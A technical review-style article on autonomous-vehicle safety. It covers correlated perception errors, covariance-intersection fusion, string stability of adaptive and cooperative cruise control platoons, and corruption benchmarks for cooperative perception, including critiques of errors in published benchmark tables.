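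Shared conditions can make two observers' errors correlated even when neither observer affects the other. Suppose each observer misses 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 32% in fog, and fog is present 10% of the time. The average miss rate is still 5%. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both observers miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.32² = 1.06% of pedestrians, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.17. In fog alone, the share of pedestrians that both miss is above 10%.

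Other shared causes include:

- **The same model or training data.** Two detectors that learned from images with few dark coats may both miss a person in one, even from different angles.
- **Satellite positioning.** Interference or signal reflections from tall buildings can displace several cars at once.
- **A shared map.** If the map shows the kerb in the wrong place, every car that uses it may conclude that the pedestrian is still on the pavement.

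A cause shared by a whole fleet can also bring many of its vehicles to a stop together.

Using different types of sensor removes some of these causes. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar still measures distances. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that this redundancy can fail when software freezes or delays data before fusion. It can also fail when an external disturbance coincides with wear or a shifted sensor, because the resulting errors may look like normal clutter and a fault detector built for single faults may miss them.

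Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of neural networks that classified small images of letters or everyday objects. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same data and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate data. Changing the network's architecture made almost no difference, so detectors from two suppliers may make the same mistakes even if their network designs differ. The values do not transfer directly to two vehicles, because both networks saw the same image, while two vehicles see the road from different positions.

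Proving that a correlation is low also takes a lot of labelled data. Suppose two detectors each fail once in 1,000 cases, and a developer wants to claim that they fail together only about once in a million. The correlation then has to be around 0.001 or lower. By the formula from Gottschalk and colleagues, confirming this takes about 2.7 million labelled cases, even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the combined system directly takes about 3 million cases without a failure, so arguing from redundancy saves almost no testing.

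Error rates also depend on the rule for combining observers. If the ego vehicle accepts a detection from any of three independent observers, each with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it misses about 0.01% of objects but has a false-alarm rate of about 3%. If it requires two of the three to agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.03% and the miss rate rises to 0.7%. Requiring agreement would also mean rejecting a detection of the pedestrian behind the truck if only one camera could see her.

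### Counting the same information twice

Observers can also appear independent when they are repeating each other. Suppose the ego vehicle estimates a cyclist's position with a variance of 1 m², a standard deviation of 1 metre, and sends the estimate to a partner that cannot see him. The partner includes it in its own object list, and the ego vehicle receives it back. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Analysis of Set-theoretic and Stochastic Models for Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, describe this loop as a basic problem of distributed sensor networks. If the ego vehicle treats the returned estimate as independent, it combines the variances P₁ and P₂ like this:

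1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

The variance falls to 0.5 m². At ten messages a second, ten returns take one second and reduce the variance to 0.09 m², a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, although nobody has measured the cyclist again.

This overconfidence can make the tracker reject correct data. A common test divides the squared distance between the expected and measured positions by the sum of their variances, and rejects the measurement if the result is above 3.84 (the 95% limit in one dimension). Suppose the ego vehicle's own sensor places the cyclist 2 metres from the tracked position, with a variance of 0.25 m². With the correct variance for the tracked position, the result is 4/1.25 = 3.2, and the tracker accepts the measurement. With the falsely reduced variance, the result is 4/0.34 = 11.7, and the tracker rejects it.

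The ego vehicle cannot easily recognize its own information in a partner's message. In the message format used by *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a tracked object's ID number is unique only within the sender's list. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, consider it impossible to track which sensor originally supplied what in a network where data can travel along many routes.

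Covariance intersection is a fusion rule for this situation. It gives the two estimates weights that add up to one:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P × [ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the estimated positions, and P₁ and P₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe the uncertainty in each direction. The software chooses the weight ω between 0 and 1 to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. If the cyclist's estimate comes back unchanged, the variance stays at 1 m² for any weight. As long as neither input understates its own uncertainty, the rule never understates the combined uncertainty, whatever the correlation.

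This caution makes the combined estimate less precise than it could be when the observers really are independent. In one dimension, the rule keeps the estimate with the lower variance and ignores the other. The one-dimensional example given by Forsling and colleagues shows that the combined uncertainty is not always smaller than that of every input, although *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception* (2022), which applies the rule to object lists from partners, describes it that way. The rule gains more when the observers are uncertain in different directions. Suppose one has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres from left to right and 2 metres from front to back, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives 0.42 metres in both directions, compared with 0.30 for a rule that assumes independence.

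Reinhardt and colleagues also object that, in one dimension, the rule can give more weight to a single outlier with a small stated variance than to many sources with larger ones. A roadside unit with a 1.2-metre calibration offset that reports a standard deviation of 0.3 metres would have this effect. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that the rule gives the tightest safe bound for two estimates with completely unknown correlation. For three or more, the bound is not necessarily the tightest. The rule also combines only positions and speeds, not evidence that an object exists, so a repeated report of a ghost can still look like confirmation.

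### From detection errors to danger on the road

These formulas give the conditions for an error, but not how often those conditions occur or how the planner responds. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) tries to account for some of this by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of a dangerous traffic situation in each speed range. Its figures for motorway driving imply that about 20% of severe perception errors could lead to a failure of the whole vehicle. The calculation assumes that the miss rate does not depend on speed, which the paper questions. Multiplying the two also assumes that errors are no more likely in dangerous situations than in others. This assumption does not hold at the intersection, where the truck both hides the pedestrian and makes her sudden appearance dangerous.

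Errors that change from one report to the next can also do more harm than constant ones. A constant offset of 0.5 metres does not affect an oncoming car's estimated speed, but if the error changes by 0.5 metres between two reports 100 milliseconds apart, a simple speed calculation is wrong by 5 m/s. *The missing link* (2021) describes how repeated position errors can lead to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn. Missed detections may do less harm. In the car-following simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the vehicle ahead more than about 75% of the time did not reduce collisions further.

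## How a disturbance spreads along a line of connected vehicles

When a car brakes for a ghost vehicle, the cars behind it brake too, including those that never received the false detection. If each one brakes slightly harder than the one ahead, a small dip in speed at the front can become a full stop at the back. A line of vehicles is string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next.

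### The gain from one vehicle to the next

Suppose a car's speed rises and falls by 1 m/s in a regular wave. The car behind it follows with a wave of the same period but possibly a different height. The ratio of the two heights is the gain, and it depends on the frequency ω, which is how fast the wave repeats. A line of identical vehicles is string stable if

gain(ω) = follower's speed variation / predecessor's speed variation ≤ 1 for every frequency ω

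Gains multiply along the line. With a gain of 1.1 per vehicle, a disturbance grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 over ten vehicles, so a 5 km/h dip in speed becomes a 13 km/h dip. With a gain of 0.9, it shrinks to about a third, or 1.7 km/h. The condition covers every frequency because real braking mixes slow and fast waves, and the wave with the highest gain dominates after enough vehicles.

### What the message adds

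Adaptive cruise control (ACC) follows the car ahead using only the vehicle's own sensors, usually a radar. Most systems keep a fixed standstill distance plus a constant time gap, so a one-second gap adds 25 metres at 25 m/s. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also receives the acceleration of the car ahead through vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication. Vehicles that follow each other closely in this way form a platoon.

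If the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s², after 0.2 seconds it is only 0.6 m/s slower and 6 centimetres closer, a change that radar can barely distinguish from noise. As soon as the braking car's message arrives, the following car has the full deceleration value of 3 m/s².

A simple controller shows how much this matters:

acceleration = k₁ × (distance − desired distance) + k₂ × (predecessor's speed − own speed) + m × (predecessor's acceleration)

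The desired distance grows with the time gap h, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts. The factor m is 1 if the car knows its predecessor's acceleration exactly and 0 if it has no information about it. Ignoring delays, the gain stays at or below 1 at every frequency if

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2(1 − m)

With a perfect message, the right-hand side is zero, so any time gap is enough. Without the message, the right-hand side is 2, and the car needs a longer time gap or stronger reactions. For m = 0, this is the general stability condition from *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025), applied to this controller.

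Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) estimated k₁ and k₂ by fitting a similar model to production cars in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* For a full-size sedan at its shortest following setting, they found k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and a time gap of 0.82 seconds. By the formula, the sedan would need a gap of about 2.5 seconds to be string stable, or about 3.5 seconds with its sensing delay of 0.95 seconds included. If its controller also used 85% of the predecessor's acceleration as an input, a gap of 0.43 seconds would be enough, ignoring the delay.

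### When the message is lost

A CACC vehicle that stops receiving messages becomes an ACC vehicle, but it is still driving at the short gap that only the messages made safe for the line. Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues (2015), in *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, designed a fallback between the two modes. When the loss persists, the follower estimates its predecessor's acceleration from its own measurements of distance and relative speed. They give these minimum time gaps for string stability:

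| Mode | Source of the predecessor's acceleration | Minimum time gap | Distance at 100 km/h, without standstill distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACC | V2V message | 0.25 s | 7 m |
| Degraded CACC | On-board estimate | 1.23 s | 34 m |
| ACC | None | 3.16 s | 88 m |

The values apply to one controller tuning, but their order follows from the formula. An estimate lags behind the true acceleration and usually understates it, so it replaces only part of the message.

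The change of mode can itself disrupt traffic, because followers must slow down to open their gaps. Increasing the time gap from 0.25 to 1.23 seconds at 100 km/h adds 27 metres, which takes about 14 seconds if the follower drives 2 m/s slower than its predecessor. If interference cuts off ten followers at once and each opens its gap at that rate, the last one has to drive 20 m/s slower than the leader, at about 28 km/h. A common-cause failure of the radio channel can therefore create a traffic jam even if every vehicle enters its fallback correctly. Opening the gaps more slowly avoids the jam but leaves the platoon string unstable for longer.

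In *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability*, Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier fallback strategies for assuming a fixed time gap, and instead adjust the gap to the reliability of the network. Vehicles can then start to move apart while some messages are still arriving, but they take up more road space whenever the network is poor.

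Delay has a similar effect to loss, because an old acceleration value describes braking that may already have ended. *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays* (2026) analyses CACC vehicles that follow a human driver and receive messages with random delays. Its model includes drivetrain lag, air resistance and rolling resistance. As the title indicates, the analysis concerns expected behaviour, and a disturbance that shrinks on average can still grow during a run of long delays.

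String stability does not rule out a collision either. The gain condition assumes vehicles can brake as hard as the controller commands. Suppose two cars are driving at 25 m/s with a time gap of 0.25 seconds, or about 6 metres. If the first brakes at 8 m/s² and the second can brake at only 6 m/s², the second needs 13 metres more to stop and hits the first, even if it reacts instantly. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) therefore starts from string-stable settings and calculates the smallest distance between vehicles when packet losses and sudden braking coincide.

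### Measurements on the road

Most road measurements are of ACC, because CACC is not on general sale. Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. In the first part of the study, one test car at a time followed a lead car that drove a set speed profile, for more than 1,200 miles in total. The models fitted to the data were string unstable for all seven cars, at both the shortest and the longest gap setting.

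An experiment to check this result used eight vehicles in a line, seven of them identical sedans with ACC at the shortest setting. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the last dropped below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and returned control to the driver. The 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph, an average gain of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had predicted a dip of only 21 mph, so it underestimated the instability.

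The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, ran several test campaigns in 2018 and 2019. In one, five ACC cars at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden were string unstable in all conditions. *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest campaign, which tested ten cars from seven brands in Hungary in October 2019. On a nearly flat circular track, a programmed lead car drove at 30 or 40 km/h, braked at 3 m/s² and then returned to its original speed. The team analysed 33 such disturbances.

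With the short gap setting, the typical disturbance more than doubled between the second vehicle and the last. It stayed about the same with the medium setting and fell to almost half with the long one. With all ten cars in line, a doubling means the disturbance grows by an average factor of only 1.08 from one car to the next, which a passenger would hardly notice.

Differences between the tests may explain why the favourable result for long gaps seems to contradict Gunter and colleagues. At 30 km/h, the long setting in Ciuffo and colleagues' tests sometimes produced time gaps of more than 4 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds in the American tests. Ciuffo and colleagues also used a weaker criterion in this comparison, which required only that the disturbance be smaller at the last vehicle than at the second and allowed it to grow in between. The fitted models in the American study had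 to satisfy the stability condition at every frequency.

Results were worse on a second track with hills and curves. The lead car held its speed with cruise control, so the road caused the disturbances. Where a descent turned into a climb, the first car in a short-gap platoon slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. Even with long gaps, the disturbance grew over the first few cars and shrank only towards the end of the line. Nobody crashed during the campaign, but drivers or automatic emergency braking had to intervene several times.

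These cars are now seven or more years old. In November 2023, the JRC drove three newer Level 2 cars for about 3,000 kilometres in Germany. *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of them could not hold a constant speed even behind a leader that did. Its speed rose and fell by an average of 0.92 m/s with a period of about 27 seconds. The car produced this disturbance itself, and the car behind it failed to damp it.

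To estimate the effect on longer lines, Donà and colleagues added the oscillation to the leader's speed in simulations. Root-mean-square acceleration rose by 50% in a line of five vehicles and by 111% in a line of twenty, while traffic flow fell by only 0.03% and 1.5%, respectively. They caution that real cars may ignore small speed changes ahead, in which case the simulated effects are too large.

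Other evidence suggests that instability is avoidable. At least one type-approved Level 3 system for motorway congestion has damped disturbances that the same car's ACC amplified, at nearly the same time gap. Electric motors may also help because they respond faster. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) compared electric and combustion cars using ACC behind leaders with similar speed profiles. The electric cars drove more smoothly at shorter following distances and had over 85% fewer critical safety events. But the two groups also differed in brand and software, so the motor may not explain the whole difference. The data come from the Joint Research Centre's *Open ACC Database* (2026), which contains only a few trajectories of manual driving for comparison.

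That gap matters because human drivers are often string unstable too. Korbmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which 22 human drivers on a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues accept that an unstable ACC could amplify disturbances less than people do.

There is much less road evidence for CACC, and it comes from experimental vehicles. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) used a platoon of four in which a vehicle could take account of two predecessors. The team chose settings that met the string stability condition, confirmed this in simulation and then ran the platoon on the road from a standstill. With only three followers, a gain of 1.05 per follower would enlarge a disturbance by 16%, which is easy to miss among measurement errors.

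### Controllers that learn

The controllers described so far are mostly short formulas written by engineers. A learned controller replaces the formula with a neural network that takes in distances, speeds and messages and outputs an acceleration. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward for good results such as smooth driving at a safe distance.

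Learning is attractive when the radio link changes in ways that a fixed formula was not designed to handle. *DCT-MARL* (2025) trains the controllers of several connected vehicles together and lets the communication pattern between them change. The paper argues that most earlier work treats delay and packet loss separately, although they interact. If a vehicle sends a message every 100 milliseconds and each takes 100 milliseconds to arrive, the newest information is at most 200 milliseconds old. After two losses in a row, it can be 400 milliseconds old. Earlier reinforcement-learning studies of platoons often assumed perfect communication or a fixed delay, so they provide little evidence about such cases.

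Results from training or simulation also depend on how the losses are generated. If each message has an independent 10% chance of being lost, five losses in a row occur about once every three hours at ten messages a second. A truck between two antennas can block far more than five messages in a row, and may do so every time it merges into the platoon. Training or simulation that uses only independent losses almost never exposes a controller to such long runs.

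Proving that a disturbance shrinks along the line is harder when the controller is a neural network than when it is a formula. The gain condition relies on the controller being linear, so that doubling the disturbance doubles the response. A neural network's response may not be proportional to the disturbance, so a gain below 1 for gentle braking does not guarantee a gain below 1 for hard braking.

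Engineers can still check how a network responds to small disturbances. At a given speed, they measure how much its acceleration changes with the distance to the predecessor (a), its own speed (b) and the predecessor's speed (c). Korbmacher and colleagues give the stability conditions a > 0, b < 0 and b² − c² ≥ 2a. If a network has a = 0.1, b = −0.6 and c = 0.5, a vehicle using it settles down again behind a leader with a steady speed, because the first two conditions are enough for that. But b² − c² is 0.11 and 2a is 0.2, so a line of such vehicles amplifies slow waves. A test with one follower might not reveal this problem, and engineers have to repeat the check across the speed range.

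This calculation does not cover hard braking or lost messages. For conventional controllers, formal results do extend to imperfect communication. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* cites a design with proven limits on the spacing error under specified network conditions. Reinforcement learning alone does not produce such limits, because the reward measures performance only in the situations that occur during training.

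Learned controllers have also been tested outside simulation. Korbmacher and colleagues report that the American CIRCLES project tested an ACC controller trained by reinforcement learning within a fleet of 100 vehicles in real traffic. A road test includes real drivetrains and drivers who cut in, which simulators often simplify, but it covers only the disturbances that occur on the test days. A controller that uses V2V messages would also have to be tested during long losses of the radio link.

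## Dataset tests with degraded sensors

Formulas for shared perception take a detector's miss rate as given. Researchers run detectors on software-degraded recordings to find out how much that rate rises in fog, in darkness or after a camera fails.

The result is a corruption benchmark, built from a dataset in which people have already marked every road user. Researchers add one corruption at a time to the recordings, at several strengths, and run the unchanged detector on them. Fog added in software does not move the pedestrian, so her label stays valid and any drop in AP comes from the corruption. Real fog would not allow this comparison, because nobody can record the same traffic both in fog and in clear air.

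Robustness benchmarks normally use corrupted recordings only for testing. The toolkit for *RCP-Bench* generates them only from the test portion of each dataset, and the detectors train on clean data. A network trained on the same simulated fog as in the test might learn the quirks of the software and still fail in real fog.

The labels distort the results because they include objects that no camera could have seen at the simulated visibility. If the software reduces visibility to 50 metres, for example, an undetected car 100 metres away still counts as missed. Part of the measured loss is therefore unavoidable, and a careful driver would slow down in such conditions.

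### Cameras and lidar on one vehicle

Several benchmarks test vehicles that drive alone. MultiCorrupt covers object detection, and *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds networks that map lanes and kerbs while the car drives. It tests six detectors and four map networks, all combining cameras with lidar, on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. Of its 16 corruptions, ten are single types and six pair a camera fault with a lidar fault. Each has three strengths. Fog, for example, limits visibility to 300, 150 or 50 metres, and a camera failure removes two, four or five of the car's six views.

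Their resilience score is the share of the clean score that remains, averaged over the three strengths, so it is the counterpart of relative corruption error. The clean score for detectors is NDS, which combines AP with errors in position, size, speed and heading. Multiplying the two gives the average score under corruption:

| Detector | Clean NDS | Share kept | NDS under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
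| Is-Fusion | 74.0 | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| CMT | 72.9 | 67.2% | 49.0 |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 54.9% | 39.2 |

Is-Fusion leads on clean data, but CMT leads under corruption. A buyer who compared only the clean scores would see three nearly equal detectors.

Two kinds of sensor do not automatically back each other up. CMT keeps 70% of its score when camera images go missing and 65% when the lidar loses some of its beams. If the sensors fully backed each other up, either fault alone would lower the score only slightly. When both faults occur together, CMT keeps 46% of its score, which is almost exactly 70% of 65%.

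Oddly, BEVFusion keeps 30.25% with fewer lidar beams whether or not its cameras also fail. With the other two lidar faults, camera failure changes the result by at most 0.01 points. Either the cameras contribute nothing once the lidar is degraded, or someone entered the results for paired faults in the columns for single faults.

The performance loss also depends on the task. In snow, the detectors keep 72% to 83% of their score, but the map networks keep only 20% to 24%. Hao and colleagues attribute this to snow covering the road and weakening the lidar's reflections. A car that uses both could still detect the vehicles around it but lose track of its lane.

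Averaging scores over several strengths of degradation can hide a sudden failure. In fog, the detectors' scores hold steady at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres, then drop sharply at 50 metres. To set the limits of the operational design domain, an engineer needs to know where that drop begins.

### Degrading the ego vehicle or its partners

In cooperative perception, it also matters whose sensors fail. *RCP-Bench* tests ten cooperative perception models on corrupted versions of three datasets. OPV2V and V2XSet come from a driving simulator, while DAIR-V2X pairs a real vehicle with a real roadside unit. The 14 corruptions include poor lighting, fog, frost, snow, three kinds of blur, three kinds of image noise, a reduced number of colours, camera failure and a time shift between the vehicles' images.

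*RCP-Bench* distinguishes six cases. One degrades only the ego vehicle's cameras, and another only the partners' cameras. The other four degrade the cameras of all vehicles, with the same corruption, the same corruption plus a time shift, different corruptions for the ego vehicle and its partners, or a corruption in traffic scenes unlike those in the training data.

Two measures summarize the first two cases. NegC, with values above 100 for harm, covers degraded partners. The positive collaborative coefficient, PosC, measures how much healthy partners help a degraded ego vehicle. Published values for two detectors fit this formula:

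PosC = AP with a degraded ego vehicle and clean partners − AP of an equally degraded vehicle alone

mNegC and mPosC, the averages of the two measures, cover ten corruptions. They leave out the time shift, and also fog, frost and snow, which would rarely affect only one vehicle at an intersection. Two tables in the supplement list values under PosC that appear to be the AP before the subtraction, which makes the benefit from partners look larger than it is.

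The table below shows the underlying AP values, which are easier to interpret, for darkness on OPV2V at an IoU threshold of 0.5. All the detectors except late fusion combine neural features. For comparison, a single vehicle with clean cameras reaches an AP of 35.7.

| Detector | All clean | Clean ego vehicle, dark partners | Dark ego vehicle, clean partners | All dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 68.4 | 35.7 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
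| V2X-ViT | 58.6 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| DiscoNet | 47.3 | 29.5 | 18.7 | 8.6 |
| V2VNet | 46.6 | 18.1 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Max | 45.9 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| CoBEVT | 40.5 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| F-Cooper | 34.9 | 21.4 | 21.8 | 11.5 |

When the partner vehicles' camera images are dark, all six networks that fuse features perform worse than the single vehicle. V2VNet achieves only about half of what the ego vehicle would alone, even though the ego vehicle's own cameras work properly. Dead cameras and motion blur have similar effects. Across the three corruptions, these networks perform worse than the single vehicle in 15 of 18 combinations. The exceptions are V2X-ViT with dead cameras or motion blur and DiscoNet with motion blur. F-Cooper performs slightly worse than the single vehicle even when every camera is clean.

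Late fusion matches the single vehicle, probably because a detector that receives an almost black image produces hardly any boxes. The partners then have little to send, and the ego vehicle's own detections remain largely unchanged. A network that fuses features still receives a full grid of numbers computed from the black image and mixes them into its own features. With out-of-focus partners, however, late fusion's NegC is 101.6, which corresponds to an AP of 34.7, one point below the single vehicle. False boxes from the partners would explain this loss.

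An ego vehicle with cameras this dark detects practically nothing on its own, but late fusion with clean partners still reaches an AP of 50.8. The networks that fuse features gain much less, between 6 and 22 points of AP. At the intersection, a car whose cameras fail at night could still detect the pedestrian using the roadside unit's data, provided that its software keeps its own useless images from corrupting that data.

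The harm to a healthy vehicle comes from the difference in quality between it and its partners. When the same corruption affects all vehicles, every cooperative detector in the OPV2V tests still has a higher average AP at this threshold than a single vehicle with that corruption.

Degraded partners do not always do harm. On V2XSet, V2X-ViT has an average NegC of 91, and with dark partners it reaches an AP of about 35, compared with 30 for the single vehicle. The two tests use networks with the same names but different simulated scenes, so a result from one dataset is not enough to show whether a design is safe to use.

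The most damaging corruptions are not those that change the image most. Gaussian noise, the grain that appears in dim light, barely shifts the distribution of pixel values, yet detectors lose 74% to 95% of their clean AP on OPV2V when it is added. Reducing the number of colours shifts the distribution more, but the detectors lose 26% to 40%. *RCP-Bench* also lists snow among the mildest corruptions, but its results show losses of 69% to 87%.

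According to the project's own summary of *RCP-Bench*, simple ways of fusing features can outperform complex ones under corruption. More cameras and more partners make the detectors more stable, although the benefit shrinks beyond four.

### Errors in the published tables

The supplement to *RCP-Bench* needs checking before anyone uses it to rank designs. On OPV2V, late fusion has identical relative corruption errors at IoU thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 for 13 of the 14 corruptions. This is hardly possible, because its clean AP is 82.57 at 0.3 and 68.41 at 0.5. On the other two datasets, the errors at the two thresholds match for every corruption.

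The supplement gives late fusion an AP of 51.76 in overly bright images at a threshold of 0.3. This is 37.3% below its clean AP at 0.3 but 24.3% below its clean AP at 0.5. Both tables list the error as 24.3%, so the tables for 0.3 seem to contain the results for 0.5.

This affects the ranking under corruption. At the 0.5 threshold, late fusion has a higher average AP than V2X-ViT, 26.6 compared with 22.2. At 0.3, V2X-ViT appears to lead with 31.2 to 28.1, but nearly all the values behind the 28.1 belong to the 0.5 threshold, so late fusion's real average at 0.3 must be higher.

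A second error concerns V2X-ViT on V2XSet at a threshold of 0.7. The supplement gives an average AP of 33.1 under corruption, but the 14 values in the same column average 12.6. Neither error affects the darkness results in the table above.

### Training for bad partners

*RCP-Bench* proposes two changes to training, neither of which uses corrupted images. RCP-Drop withholds data from randomly chosen partners so that the network also learns to work without them. RCP-Mix blends the mean and standard deviation of the ego vehicle's features with those of its partners' features. For example, if one vehicle's features have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another's have 4 and 3, an equal blend rescales the features to a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. This changes the numerical "style" of the features, much as different light would, while the objects in the scene stay the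 same.

The table shows the effect on two networks tested on OPV2V at an IoU threshold of 0.5. "Recalibration" means adapting the normalization layers to the current images. Lower is better for mNegC, and higher is better for the other columns.

| Network and method | Clean AP | Average AP, all vehicles corrupted | mNegC | mPosC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFuse | 37.1 | 16.0 | 121.6 | 17.0 |
| + recalibration | 36.1 | 22.4 | 126.0 | 18.9 |
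| + recalibration, RCP-Mix | 43.1 | 28.9 | 115.0 | 22.5 |
| + recalibration, RCP-Drop | 45.2 | 27.6 | 115.6 | 18.2 |
| + recalibration, both | 49.3 | 26.8 | 117.6 | 17.2 |
| CoBEVT | 40.5 | 15.9 | 111.5 | 14.3 |
| + recalibration | 42.7 | 27.9 | 112.9 | 18.3 |
| + recalibration, RCP-Mix | 48.3 | 31.8 | 109.1 | 23.4 |
| + recalibration, RCP-Drop | 47.8 | 30.7 | 109.5 | 20.1 |
| + recalibration, both | 54.5 | 32.6 | 109.2 | 23.0 |

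Recalibration alone helps when all vehicles are degraded but makes degraded partners more harmful to a healthy ego vehicle. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that bad images from partners distort the shared statistics. Recalibration also reduces accuracy when cameras fail completely. With dead cameras on all vehicles, it lowers AttFuse's AP from 22.3 to 11.8, possibly because the blank images pull the statistics away from those of the working cameras.

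Each of the two training methods improves every column compared with recalibration alone, except that RCP-Drop slightly lowers AttFuse's mPosC. Using both gives the best clean AP but not always the best robustness. For AttFuse, the combination does worse than either method alone in the three corruption columns. *RCP-Bench* suggests that the network overfits the clean training data when both methods are used.

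None of the versions removes the harm. If the reference vehicle is the same throughout, CoBEVT's best mNegC of 109.1 corresponds to an average AP of about 30 with degraded partners, six points lower than the vehicle achieves with only its own sensors. For AttFuse, the gap is almost ten points.

RCP-Drop also involves a trade-off. In tests with AttFuse at fixed rates, withholding partners' data 30% of the time gave an mPosC of 20.9, but withholding it 90% of the time cut this to 10.2, because a network that rarely receives its partners' data in training learns little about using it. RCP-Drop instead varies the rate during training. It adds about 5 points to the average AP under corruption, which is 22.4 with recalibration alone and 27.6 with both. The supplement credits RCP-Drop with the full rise from 16.0 to 27.6, about 12 points, but that includes the gain from recalibration.

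Batch size, the number of scenes that the network processes together during training, can matter as much as either remedy. *RCP-Bench* raised it from one to four for one comparison, and AttFuse then averaged 29.8 under corruption without RCP-Mix and 33.2 with it. The larger batch alone gave a higher score than every AttFuse version in the table, so researchers should compare a new remedy with a well-tuned baseline before crediting it with robustness.

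### The same question for lidar

Lidar does not depend on daylight, but fog and snow scatter its pulses and leave fewer points on each object. *DSRC* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that applies six lidar corruptions to the OPV2V and DAIR-V2X datasets: missing beams, motion blur, fog, snow, interference between sensors (crosstalk) and a different type of lidar.

They also proposed DSRC, a detector that learns from a second network, the teacher. The teacher receives an easier version of each scene, in which each object includes the points that all vehicles recorded on it and every point is labelled as belonging to an object or not. The student, the network that later runs in the vehicle, receives only the ordinary sparse points. In training, it learns to reproduce the teacher's final detections and its internal features before and after fusion, and to reconstruct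 the full point cloud from the fused features. The student thus learns to infer a whole car from a few points, as it must in fog, although it trains only on clean data. The vehicle does not need the teacher after training, so the method adds no computing time on the road.

The averages over the six corruptions, calculated here from the published AP values at an IoU threshold of 0.5, are as follows:

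| Detector | OPV2V, clean | OPV2V, corrupted | DAIR-V2X, clean | DAIR-V2X, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 78.9 | 62.9 | 54.2 | 36.9 |
| Late fusion | 87.5 | 78.2 | 56.3 | 42.1 |
| V2VNet | 92.3 | 80.2 | 61.9 | 46.4 |
| CoAlign | 91.1 | 76.7 | 68.2 | 49.6 |
| DSRC | 92.6 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 51.2 |

DSRC has the highest average on both datasets, but its lead is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that it beats the best earlier method by 8.5 points in fog on OPV2V, where "best earlier method" means the best network that fuses features. Plain late fusion reaches 82.9 in the same fog, 0.6 points behind DSRC. On the real data of DAIR-V2X, DSRC keeps 74% of its clean AP and CoAlign keeps 73%, so most of DSRC's lead there already exists in clear weather. V2VNet beats DSRC in snow on that dataset, by 48.3 to 45.4.

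The losses are much smaller than in the camera tests, but the two benchmarks use different corruptions and strengths, so they do not show that lidar is more robust. Cooperation usually still helps with degraded lidar. On DAIR-V2X, the eight existing cooperative methods score lower than the single vehicle in 8 of 48 combinations of method and corruption, mostly with missing beams or a different type of lidar. The largest shortfall is in snow, where F-Cooper reaches an AP of 20.9, compared with 35.8 for the vehicle alone.

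The measured effect of motion blur depends strongly on the choice of threshold. DSRC loses 6 points of AP on OPV2V at a threshold of 0.5 but 19 points at 0.7, because the car remains detectable but its box is no longer precise. Blur shifts individual lidar points, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that many points move farther than the width of the 0.4-metre cells into which the detectors sort them.

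### How far the results carry over to the road

Software corruptions reproduce only part of what happens to a sensor. *RCP-Bench* uses a general-purpose library of image corruptions, which simulates fog by laying a haze pattern over the flat image. Real fog obscures objects more with distance, so it hides a distant truck before a nearby pedestrian. Hao and colleagues simulate fog more realistically by using a physical fog simulator for the lidar points and matching the image fog to it. But their traffic is still that of a clear day, without spray from other cars or people walking with umbrellas.

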